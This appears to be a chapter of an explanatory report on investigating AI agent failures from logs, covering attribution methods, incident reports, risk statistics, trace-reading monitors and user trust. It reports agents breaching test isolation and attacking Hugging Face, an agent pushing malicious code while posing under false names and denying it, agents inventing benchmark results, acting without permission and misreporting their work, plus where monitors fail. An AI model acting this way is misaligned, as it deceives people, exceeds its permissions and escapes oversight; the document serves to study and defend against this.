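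A model that is right half the time can still save an investigator work. DeFA picked a step within three of the labelled one in 72% of the Who&When runs, so a person could start by checking seven steps instead of a hundred. The less expensive version of AgentRx cost only about 18 US cents per run. But an investigator who reads a confident explanation of the wrong step may stop looking for the right one.

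### Whether fuller logs improve the result

Chen and colleagues tested directly how the contents of a trace affect attribution. They placed a recorder between the agents and their models, so that it captured every request and reply. They then removed parts of the traces and asked the same search agent to find the cause again:

| Trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
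| Without the task description, agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs of each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the difference between the first and last rows as a 76% improvement in finding the step, which is a relative figure. The complete traces led to about 29 more correct answers in 220 runs, and the method still named the wrong step in seven cases out of ten.

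Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, whose logs contain only outputs. This is good evidence for also recording what each model call received. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out both the inputs and the text of the outputs.

The experiment didn't vary fields such as approvals, old and new values, or the delegation behind an action, so it provides no evidence for or against including them. These fields help answer questions about authority and effects, which rarely come up in benchmarks built from web searches and programming tasks.

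Giving the model more text can also make the result worse. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that removes irrelevant details from a trace before another method processes it. With the filter, the best method found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of cases, 8.1 percentage points more than without it. The filter keeps the context of each call, the part Chen and colleagues found most valuable.

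Even numbering the steps in a log may help a model find the one that caused the failure. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers to the longer Who&When logs and reminded the model of the instructions that the human annotators had followed, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying that step rose from 6% to 24%. They report the two changes together, so the numbering may account for only part of the gain.

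A company should therefore record more than it shows to the model that looks for the cause. The investigator can go back to the full record if the model's filtered version leaves something out, but can't recover an input that nobody stored.

### Testing a suspect by changing the run

Apart from the Who&When Pro results, which rest on planted errors, the scores so far compare a model's answer with a human label. Neither the answer nor the label shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Ma and colleagues' DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", finds out by changing the run:

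1. It splits the log into attempts, each of which starts when the agents make a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this suspicion into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave to another agent.
4. The system restores the state just before the suspect step, applies the edit and continues from there. DoVer does this three times.

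A suspicion counts as *validated* if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns and still failed, the suspicion is *partially validated* if they came more than 20% closer to the goal and *refuted* if they made less progress. All other cases are *inconclusive*, usually because the agents didn't or couldn't carry out the edit.

Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspicions this way on web and research tasks:

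| Result | Suspicions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partially validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

GPT-4o proposed 234 suspected causes, each with a plausible reason taken from the log. Tests confirmed about one in five and refuted nearly as many. A newer model would probably do better.

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, but the agent had already opened it, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told an agent to jump to the end of a web page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs. With these changes, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

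A validated suspicion is stronger evidence than a plausible one, but it has its own weaknesses. DoVer's rule doesn't compare the edited reruns with unedited ones from the same point. Suppose the agents succeed by luck in 30% of reruns. The chance that at least two of three succeed, even with a useless edit, is then

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

so about a fifth of wrong suspicions would count as validated. If luck succeeds only 10% of the time, the figure is 2.8%. The row labelled "None" in the invoice reruns guards against this.

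An edit can also repair a run without correcting the original mistake. If the investigator has the agent ask a clerk before every payment, the fraudster gets nothing. This shows that a check at step 6 would be enough to prevent the loss, but not that step 6 was the error. The company may well add one there anyway, since it would also catch a false account number that got into the database in some other way.

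Rerunning an agent from the middle of a run requires its full state at that point, which messages alone don't provide. Ma and colleagues therefore couldn't use the published Who&When logs and had to collect new runs, saving the full state at every step, including the browsing history. For an incident months in the past, the websites and databases may have changed too. Recorded tool results can replace them up to the edited step, but after that the agent may request something it never requested in the original run.

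Chen and colleagues also let their search agent rerun parts of a task to check the steps it suspected. Its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so reruns help much less if the faulty step isn't already among those suspected.

### The Hugging Face incident

These methods assume that one agent made one decisive mistake in one run. A real incident in July 2026 was much larger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports about it on 26 August.

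METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and nobody had approved the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The exchanged messages and files were important evidence because they connected runs that otherwise looked separate. A trace identifier doesn't show that an agent in one run acted on a message from an agent in another, especially if the agents used a channel their developers hadn't planned for.

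There are also too many traces to read each one carefully. The annotators for AgentRx spent about 24 minutes on each Magentic-One run. At that rate, one person would need 480 hours, or 12 working weeks, to read 1,200 runs, not including time to compare them.

OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents straight away:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
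| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried it out |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |

OpenAI identified the likely source nine days after the attack began, and by then the victim had already made the attack public. The records could explain the agents' actions, but an alarm was also needed while the agents were acting.

The agents' motive is less certain than their number. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. An investigator can infer motive only from what the agents did and wrote, and their written reasoning may not reflect what drove them. The figure of 700 also depends on what counts as taking part, since an agent can contribute to an attack by passing on a useful file without itself attacking.

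The failure to keep the agents apart is a more useful candidate for the cause than any single agent, because the attack would probably have gone ahead even if any one of the 700 had been removed. Investigators could test this by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the systems, once with the shared board and once without it.

### Long delays and what a report should contain

Another incident took much longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026, but the company did not learn of it until August, between one and three months later.

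A company that deletes its traces after 30 days has none left to investigate if it discovers a problem later than that. Suspending deletion once an investigation begins doesn't recover records that are already deleted, so the normal retention period has to be longer than the time it usually takes to discover a problem. Companies can estimate that time only if incident reports give both the date of the event and the date of its discovery.

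The dataset behind AgentRx suggests a basic format for such reports. Each entry identifies the run, lists its failures in order with a description and a reason for each, and marks the critical one. That is enough for a benchmark, but a company also needs to know how the harm came to light, how good the evidence is and who else might be affected. A report on the invoice run could look like this, again with invented details:

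| Item | Invoice run |
|---|---|
| Harm, and evidence from outside the log | 4,800 euros paid to a fraudster; the bank's ledger and a call to the supplier |
| Event, discovery, explanation | Day 0, day 45, day 52 |
| Records available | Full trace, including the input of every model call |
| Records missing | The original email with its headers, which the mail server deleted after 30 days |
| Failures in order | Harness dropped the rule about phoning suppliers; agent changed the account number (step 4); agent paid (step 6) |
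| Decisive step | Step 4, as the agent's earliest error whose correction would have prevented the loss |
| Tests | Ten reruns for each of four changes, and ten without any change |
| Other runs affected | 31 runs in which the harness dropped the same rule |
| Still unknown | Who sent the email |

The list of missing records lets readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report. For instance, if nobody had stored the input of m4, readers could not tell whether the agent had received the rule, and "agent ignored its instructions" would be a guess.

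The count of other affected runs may be the most urgent item. In some of those 31 runs, the agent may have changed an account number but not yet paid anyone, so the company would still have time to phone the suppliers.

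## Estimating risk from traces

Once the company knows that the harness dropped the same rule in 31 other runs, it will want to know how often the agent fails, and when. A single pass rate gives only the frequency. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, it wouldn't show that all 20 false payments occurred in the 400 runs in which the agent changed an account number.

The company can divide its runs only by facts in the record. It can use the tool's name to calculate a rate for each tool. The approval field separates changes that a person confirmed from changes nobody looked at, and the source field separates account numbers that came by email from those that suppliers entered in a password-protected portal.

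### Grading actions

A wrong payment matters more than a wrong look-up, so the company should grade its agent's actions before it counts failures. It can ask whether it could reverse the action, whether the action affects anyone outside the company, and how much access (privilege) the action needs. Here are some possible grades for the accounts agent:

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Effect outside the company | Privilege | Grade |
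|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Nothing to reverse | None | Read | Low |
| Change a supplier's address | Yes | Letters may go astray | Write | Medium |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | Decides who receives later payments | Write | High |
| Pay an invoice | Only if the bank recovers the money | Immediate | Payment | High |

Both changes use the same tool, `update_supplier`, so grading by tool would be too coarse. Changes to telephone numbers should also get a high grade, because a fraudster who replaces the number first will receive the company's verification call.

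Risk combines how bad a failure is with how often it happens. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A language model reads each trace and rates every rule violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each run counts at the weight of its worst violation, so an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of its runs and an agent with a high-severity violation in 1% both score 0.99. These weights suit invoices poorly, because a loss of 4,800 euros is far more than four times as serious as a misspelt reference.

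When harm can be measured in money, the company can express the risk in euros. Twenty losses of 4,800 euros total 96,000 euros, an average of 240 euros for each of the 400 account changes. If a phone call to the supplier costs five euros of a clerk's time, checking all 400 changes would have cost 2,000 euros.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average score.

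### Calls, runs and users

The same 20 losses give very different rates depending on what the company divides by. Suppose 25 clerks started the 10,000 runs, and ten of them had at least one loss:

| Unit | Number | With a loss | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 60,000 | 20 | 0.03% | How rare are the calls that a monitor has to find? |
| Run | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | How likely is the next invoice to go wrong? |
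| Account change | 400 | 20 | 5% | How risky is this action? |
| User | 25 | 10 | 40% | How many clerks have seen the agent lose money? |

With 20 losses in 60,000 calls, a vendor could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.03% per call. That rate falls whenever the agent makes more harmless calls. If the agent started reading every email twice, it would make 70,000 calls with the same 20 losses, so its failure rate would drop even though it was no safer. A published rate should therefore come with its unit and a definition of failure.

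### The AISI test of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, ran seven models as agents on two simulated computer networks, where they had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

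Ten of 122 is 8.2%. Another 122 runs of the same test would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval indicates how different. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the AISI test, this gives about 4.5% to 14.4%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when there are no events because it gives an interval of zero width.

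The overall rate also mixes very different models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
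| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

If AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

Putting the 19 actions into the formula as if each came from a separate run would be a mistake, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The result would be 15.6%, with an interval of about 10% to 23%. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced part of AISI's technical report on his weblog, shows the effort's 34.5-hour timeline. The agent proposed the malicious code and wrote to both maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review, which could not have existed without the proposed code. The number of actions mostly reflects how long this agent kept going, and is weak evidence of how often agents start such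 efforts.

Even the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of a group of related runs and *r* is the correlation within a group. For example, if the runs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the 122 runs would be equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3.6% to 17.5%. Nobody has estimated the actual group size or correlation for this test.

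Even with an interval around it, 8.2% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising under such conditions. AISI declines to say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The filters would presumably lower the rate, but AISI would have to run the test with them on as well to measure by how much.

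### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A company may have a long record with no harmful runs. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no harmful event in 3,000 runs, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

For the accounts agent, with 109,500 runs a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 110 harmful runs a year. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 harmless runs, which would take 2.7 years, and it would have a different agent by then. If someone changes the agent's instructions every week, each version completes only 2,100 runs, and the lowest possible limit based on that version's runs alone is 0.14%.

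The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every harmful run. If the company detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

The same arithmetic restricts how finely a company can divide its runs. Here are the 10,000 runs again, with an invented breakdown of the account changes and Wilson intervals:

| Runs | Number | Losses | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.13–0.31% |
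| No account change | 9,600 | 0 | 0% | 0–0.04% |
| Account change | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3–7.6% |
| Account change, number from an email | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 4.4–10.1% |
| Account change, number from the portal | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0–3.7% |
| Account change, number from the portal, clerk approved | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0–28% |

Runs with a change that came by email are clearly riskier than runs without a change. The last row gives no useful evidence that approval helps, because ten runs without a loss are compatible with a loss rate above one in four.

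### Reading traces with software

The company has to count harmful runs before it can calculate any of these rates. Nobody has time to read 109,500 traces a year, but software can check them in three ways.

A rule describes a pattern in advance, such as "account number changed, source is an email, no call to the supplier". It takes little compute to run, and a clerk can see at once why it raised an alert, but it finds only patterns that someone has thought of.

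An anomaly detector learns what is usual and reports departures from it. It might flag an agent that requests 40 blocked payments in one run. It would be less useful for step 4, because the agent changes an account number in 4% of all runs, so such a change is not very unusual.

A model judge is a language model that reads the trace and decides whether something is wrong. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes one that checks each tool call before it runs, using the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call. It first decides whether the request is harmful, then whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and finally whether the call is safe. At step 4 it would find a harmless request from a clerk and a new account number from an outsider's email. A good judge might recognise that combination as dangerous even if nobody had written a rule for it.

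Judging a call before it runs makes it possible to block the call, but the judgment can't take into account what the agent does next. A judge that reads finished traces can use the full record, but can only report any harm after it has happened.

Even a simple alert can be valuable. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI has since said it is adding real-time monitoring of its tests.

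### What benchmark scores had hidden

Reading traces can also change how we interpret a good score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. GPT-5 then read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks and answered fixed questions about each, such as whether the agent had checked its result against a second source.

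In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found the benchmark's answers online. This didn't always raise their scores. One agent found an answer in a research paper's summary, decided not to use it, and continued the task.

Another benchmark requires agents to reproduce published research by running its code. Some agents that couldn't get the code to run guessed the results or wrote invented values into the program. A correct guess gets the same score as a correct result obtained by running the code.

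Failures can also differ in severity. On TAU-bench, a simulated airline help desk, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 instead of $100. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark can give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a customer's card details.

The transcripts also revealed that the harness for the airline tasks gave the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they excluded all the scores. The wrong charges and refunds came from these same runs, so they show that agents can make such mistakes, but not how often.

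In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the other three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent would have succeeded without the obstacle, because finding out would have required rerunning the task from that point.

Grading can also be faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's input, criteria and decision together with the agent's answer, so a reader can check whether a "fail" was the agent's mistake or the grader's.

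Kapoor and colleagues checked some of GPT-5's alerts by hand:

| Benchmark | Question | Alerts checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Did the agent break an instruction? | 49 | 87% |
| TAU-bench (airline help desk) | Did the agent use a wrong value in its final tool call? | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Did the agent check its output first? | 31 | 100% |

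By the rule of three, 31 correct alerts are compatible with up to one alert in ten being wrong. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases the judge missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts it hadn't flagged.

### Why most alerts can be false

The 87% accuracy applies to a common problem. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 reported a broken instruction in 67% of the failed tasks. Serious harm is much rarer, so the same accuracy would be much less useful in a monitor meant to detect it.

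Suppose 100 of 100,000 tool calls are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or 8.7%, are real. In a test set where half the calls are harmful, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be real. The accounts agent makes 100,000 tool calls in about eight weeks, so the company would get about 20 alerts a day, fewer than two of them real.

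Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the detector caught every harmful call, only 9.1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

The grades can also be used to reduce false alerts. The 100,000 calls come from about 16,700 runs, of which 4%, or 667, include an account change. If all 100 harmful calls are account changes, the company can apply the detector to the 667 account changes alone. It then gets 95 real alerts and about six false ones. The number of false alerts is probably too low, because a harmless account change looks more like a fraudulent one than a look-up does. But even with false alarms on 20% of the harmless changes, 46% of the alerts would be real.

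The number of alerts is also a poor estimate of the amount of harm. Here 1.09% of calls raise an alert, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. If *a* is the share of calls with an alert, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the rate of false alarms, the company can correct for this:

true rate = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001

The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate, *f*. If the company believed *f* was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate a true rate of 0.2%, twice the correct figure. For rare harms, it is safer to have someone check the alerts and count the real ones.

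Checking alerts doesn't reveal the five harmful calls that the detector missed. They are among 98,906 others, so a person reading at random would read nearly 20,000 calls, on average, for each one found. Measuring sensitivity in practice therefore means planting harmful calls and counting how many the detector flags.

### Tests of trace judges

Unsafe actions are also too rare in real use to train a judge on them at scale, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which generates artificial ones instead. It pairs each unsafe run with safe versions that are identical up to the critical step, so that the judge has to learn what makes that step unsafe.

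In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of over 1,000 traces. They took runs in which agents had used their tools correctly and edited one step in each to introduce one of 12 kinds of fault. For example, an agent uses an outdated payment tool although a newer one is available. Each trace ends at the faulty step, and the judge has to stop that tool call before it runs.

The 13 general language models tested consistently outperformed the seven guardrails, which are models trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Performance correlated strongly with skill at reading structured data (0.79) and had almost no correlation with how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave. This makes sense because a tool call is a structured record, and a model that confuses which value belongs to which field can't tell whether the value is wrong. Models also became more accurate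 later in a trace, where they could see more of the agent's behaviour.

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that current guardrails are inadequate for this work. But their test mixes dangerous faults, such as a leaked password, with untidy ones, such as a missing note about whether a tool expects text or a number. A buyer should ask for the results on each kind of fault, because a guardrail that is good at spotting missing notes may still fail to detect a leaked password.

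Some dangers appear only in a sequence of calls, such as `update_supplier` followed by `pay_invoice` in the invoice run. *SciTrace* (2026), which covers agents that assist with scientific research, reports that a judge reviewing whole tool sequences detected 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed. That figure does not measure how often the judge stopped harmless sequences.

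A judge may also miss harm that doesn't look like an attack. In a case from *TRACE* (2026), a user found an assembly line too slow, so the agent looked up the settings and raised the speed from 5 to 8. The calls were valid and the tool confirmed the change. The judge accepted the run, although the test's label was "unsafe". A faster machine can injure someone, but the judge gave too little weight to this danger, which left no suspicious text in the trace. A rule such as "speed above 6 needs a supervisor" would have caught the change.

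None of these tests measures how often agents do harm, because the people who built each test chose its share of unsafe traces. *ATBench* (2026), another collection of safe and unsafe traces, explicitly limits itself to testing the judges.

### Consistency and predictability

A pass rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each process ten kinds of invoice, and each succeeds in 80% of its runs. Agent A always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, while agent B succeeds in 80% of its runs on every kind. A company can use agent A safely by giving those two kinds to a clerk, but it can't do the same with agent B, because B's failures are spread across all ten kinds.

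Rabanser and colleagues measure this as *outcome consistency*. They run each task several times, calculate its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, because *p* is always 0 or 1. Agent B scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the pass rate. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

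Two further measures compare the actions in repeated runs, the first by type and frequency and the second by order. If the accounts agent checks the amount before changing the supplier's record in one run and afterwards in another, the two runs match perfectly on the first measure. Their order differs at two of six positions, so they score 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on the second.

*Predictability* concerns the agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how sure it was, and compared the answers with the results:

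- **Calibration** is high if, for example, the agent succeeds in about 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence.
- **Discrimination** is the chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one.
- **The Brier score** combines both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. One minus its Brier score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. But a clerk couldn't use its stated confidence to decide which invoices to check, because it is the same for every invoice.

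Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Over the two years, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Across runs of the same task, agents usually chose similar types of action but varied the order, and they often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

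The varying order makes anomaly detection harder. If an agent that is working properly does the same job in a different order each time, an unusual order is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

On the airline tasks, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. But 26 tasks with five runs each is only 130 runs. By the rule of three, a model with no serious violations in those runs could still have a serious violation rate of about 2.3%. The rate could be even higher because five runs of the same task aren't independent. The tests also used only one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to find the violations.

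### Harms outside the record

Every rate in this section counts only harm that someone could find. The assembly line trace ends with a confirmed change of speed, so an injury the following week would be in the hospital's records, not in the trace. In the AISI incident, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Without that precaution, the damage would have been on that person's computer, which AISI's logs don't cover.

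The company can add some of this information later by recording complaints, bank reversals and accident reports under the identifier of the run that caused them, but it will still miss problems that suppliers never complain about.

Past traces also cover only the conditions in which the agent has worked. AISI allowed internet access in earlier tests because it judged the risk acceptable for the models of the time, and it says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Harmless runs with older models couldn't have shown what Mythos 5 would do with the same access.

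The conditions under which a company estimated its agent's risk sometimes change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider began serving a new version of the DeepSeek R1 model under the old name on the day the new version was released. If a company using that provider had estimated its agent's risk the week before, its estimate would have applied to the old model.

When the agent gets a new model, a new tool or wider permissions, the company should therefore treat the agent's old rates as a guess and start counting again. It can require a person's approval for high-grade actions until the new version has completed enough runs. It can also test conditions that haven't yet occurred, for example by sending the agent false invoices in a copy of the system with a test bank. It should count these runs separately, because it chose how many of the invoices were false.

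## Helping users trust an agent as much as it deserves

Requiring a person's approval makes an agent safer only if the person refuses the right actions. Approving everything adds delay without protection, and refusing everything leaves the person to do the work by hand. How well people choose depends on how much they trust the agent with the particular task and on what the screen shows them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

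Trust is an attitude in which the user believes the agent can do a job and is willing to depend on it. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually does the job. Reliance is what the user then does, such as accepting, checking or refusing the agent's work.

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how much people rely on a system, especially when it is too complex for them to understand fully. Time pressure can also affect reliance. A clerk who distrusts the agent may still approve a payment because 40 more are waiting at the end of the day.

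*Misuse* is relying on automation that can't do the task well, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that can. Lee and See add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, the same clerk might let the agent look up suppliers unsupervised, skim the invoices it extracts, and phone the supplier before a first payment.

They use three terms for how well trust fits a system:

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.
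- **Resolution** is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the agent's success rate runs from 60% to 99% across tasks but a clerk's trust hardly varies, resolution is poor.
- **Specificity** is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A clerk may trust the agent to read amounts but not to handle new account numbers.

### Measuring whether trust fits

Suppose the agent processes 100 invoices from new suppliers and gets 40 of them wrong. Here is what four different users would let through:

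| User | Wrong invoices accepted | Sound invoices delayed | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95%, whatever they contain | 38 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 95 |
| Accepts 60% at random | 24 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60 |
| Stops 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 56 |
| Stops everything | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0 |

The user who accepts 60% of invoices at random matches the agent's success rate but passes 24 errors, while the user who looks at each invoice accepts nearly as many and passes only eight. So an overall acceptance rate can't show whether someone relies on the agent well. A better measure is the percentage of correct work a user accepts minus the percentage of wrong work they accept. The difference is 60 percentage points for the user who looks (80% against 20%) and zero for the other three.

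Compared with the user who looks, the user who stops everything avoids eight more errors but delays 48 more sound payments. The company should therefore prefer the user who stops everything if an error costs more than six times as much as a delay. That is clearly the case for payments of 4,800 euros to possible fraudsters, but probably not for invoices that the agent files under the wrong type of expense.

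*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) reports that researchers typically test calibration by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how often people follow it. Many studies instead ask people to rate their trust on a scale. A rating of four out of five can't be compared directly with an agent's success rate, so it doesn't show on its own whether the user trusts the agent too much.

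### What an overall rating hides

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with actual performance. Each of 418 people in the UK saw 15 assessments by a program that looks for skin cancer. Five groups received different introductions to the program. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the result a great deal.

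Only this disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and it did so in ratings of individual cases but not of the system as a whole. Participants also had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so separate questions about the three may all measure the same impression.

Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, but the participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Clerks are often in the same position, because they may not find out that a payment was wrong until weeks after they approved it.

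Trust can also differ sharply between tasks for the same agent. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and send messages from the user's own computer. After each task the students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
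| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The average trust rating across the five tasks is 3.72, which does not reveal the problem with the email. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their explicit permission. It also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

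The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. It was the only task whose result reached another person and couldn't be taken back, so it's hard to say which of these properties mattered. Pochampally and colleagues found that trust differed between tasks, and they conclude that students calibrate it for each task. But they didn't measure how often the agent really succeeded, which they would need to compare with trust to show that it was calibrated.

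*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 30 people who judged written scenarios. Trust fell sharply after an agent went further than the user wanted just once, for example by applying a change instead of suggesting it, even though the result was correct. Trust didn't necessarily recover when the agent returned to the preferred behaviour. A company that sees trust fall should therefore find out whether users doubt the agent's competence or its respect for limits, because better accuracy would do little to address doubts about limits.

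### Errors that people miss in a trace

The most direct evidence on traces comes from three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

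In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display. They could edit the plan or take over the browser, but many results were still wrong:

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in a shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family saves with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

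In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items. The participant believed this, although the trace also showed only two items in the browser.

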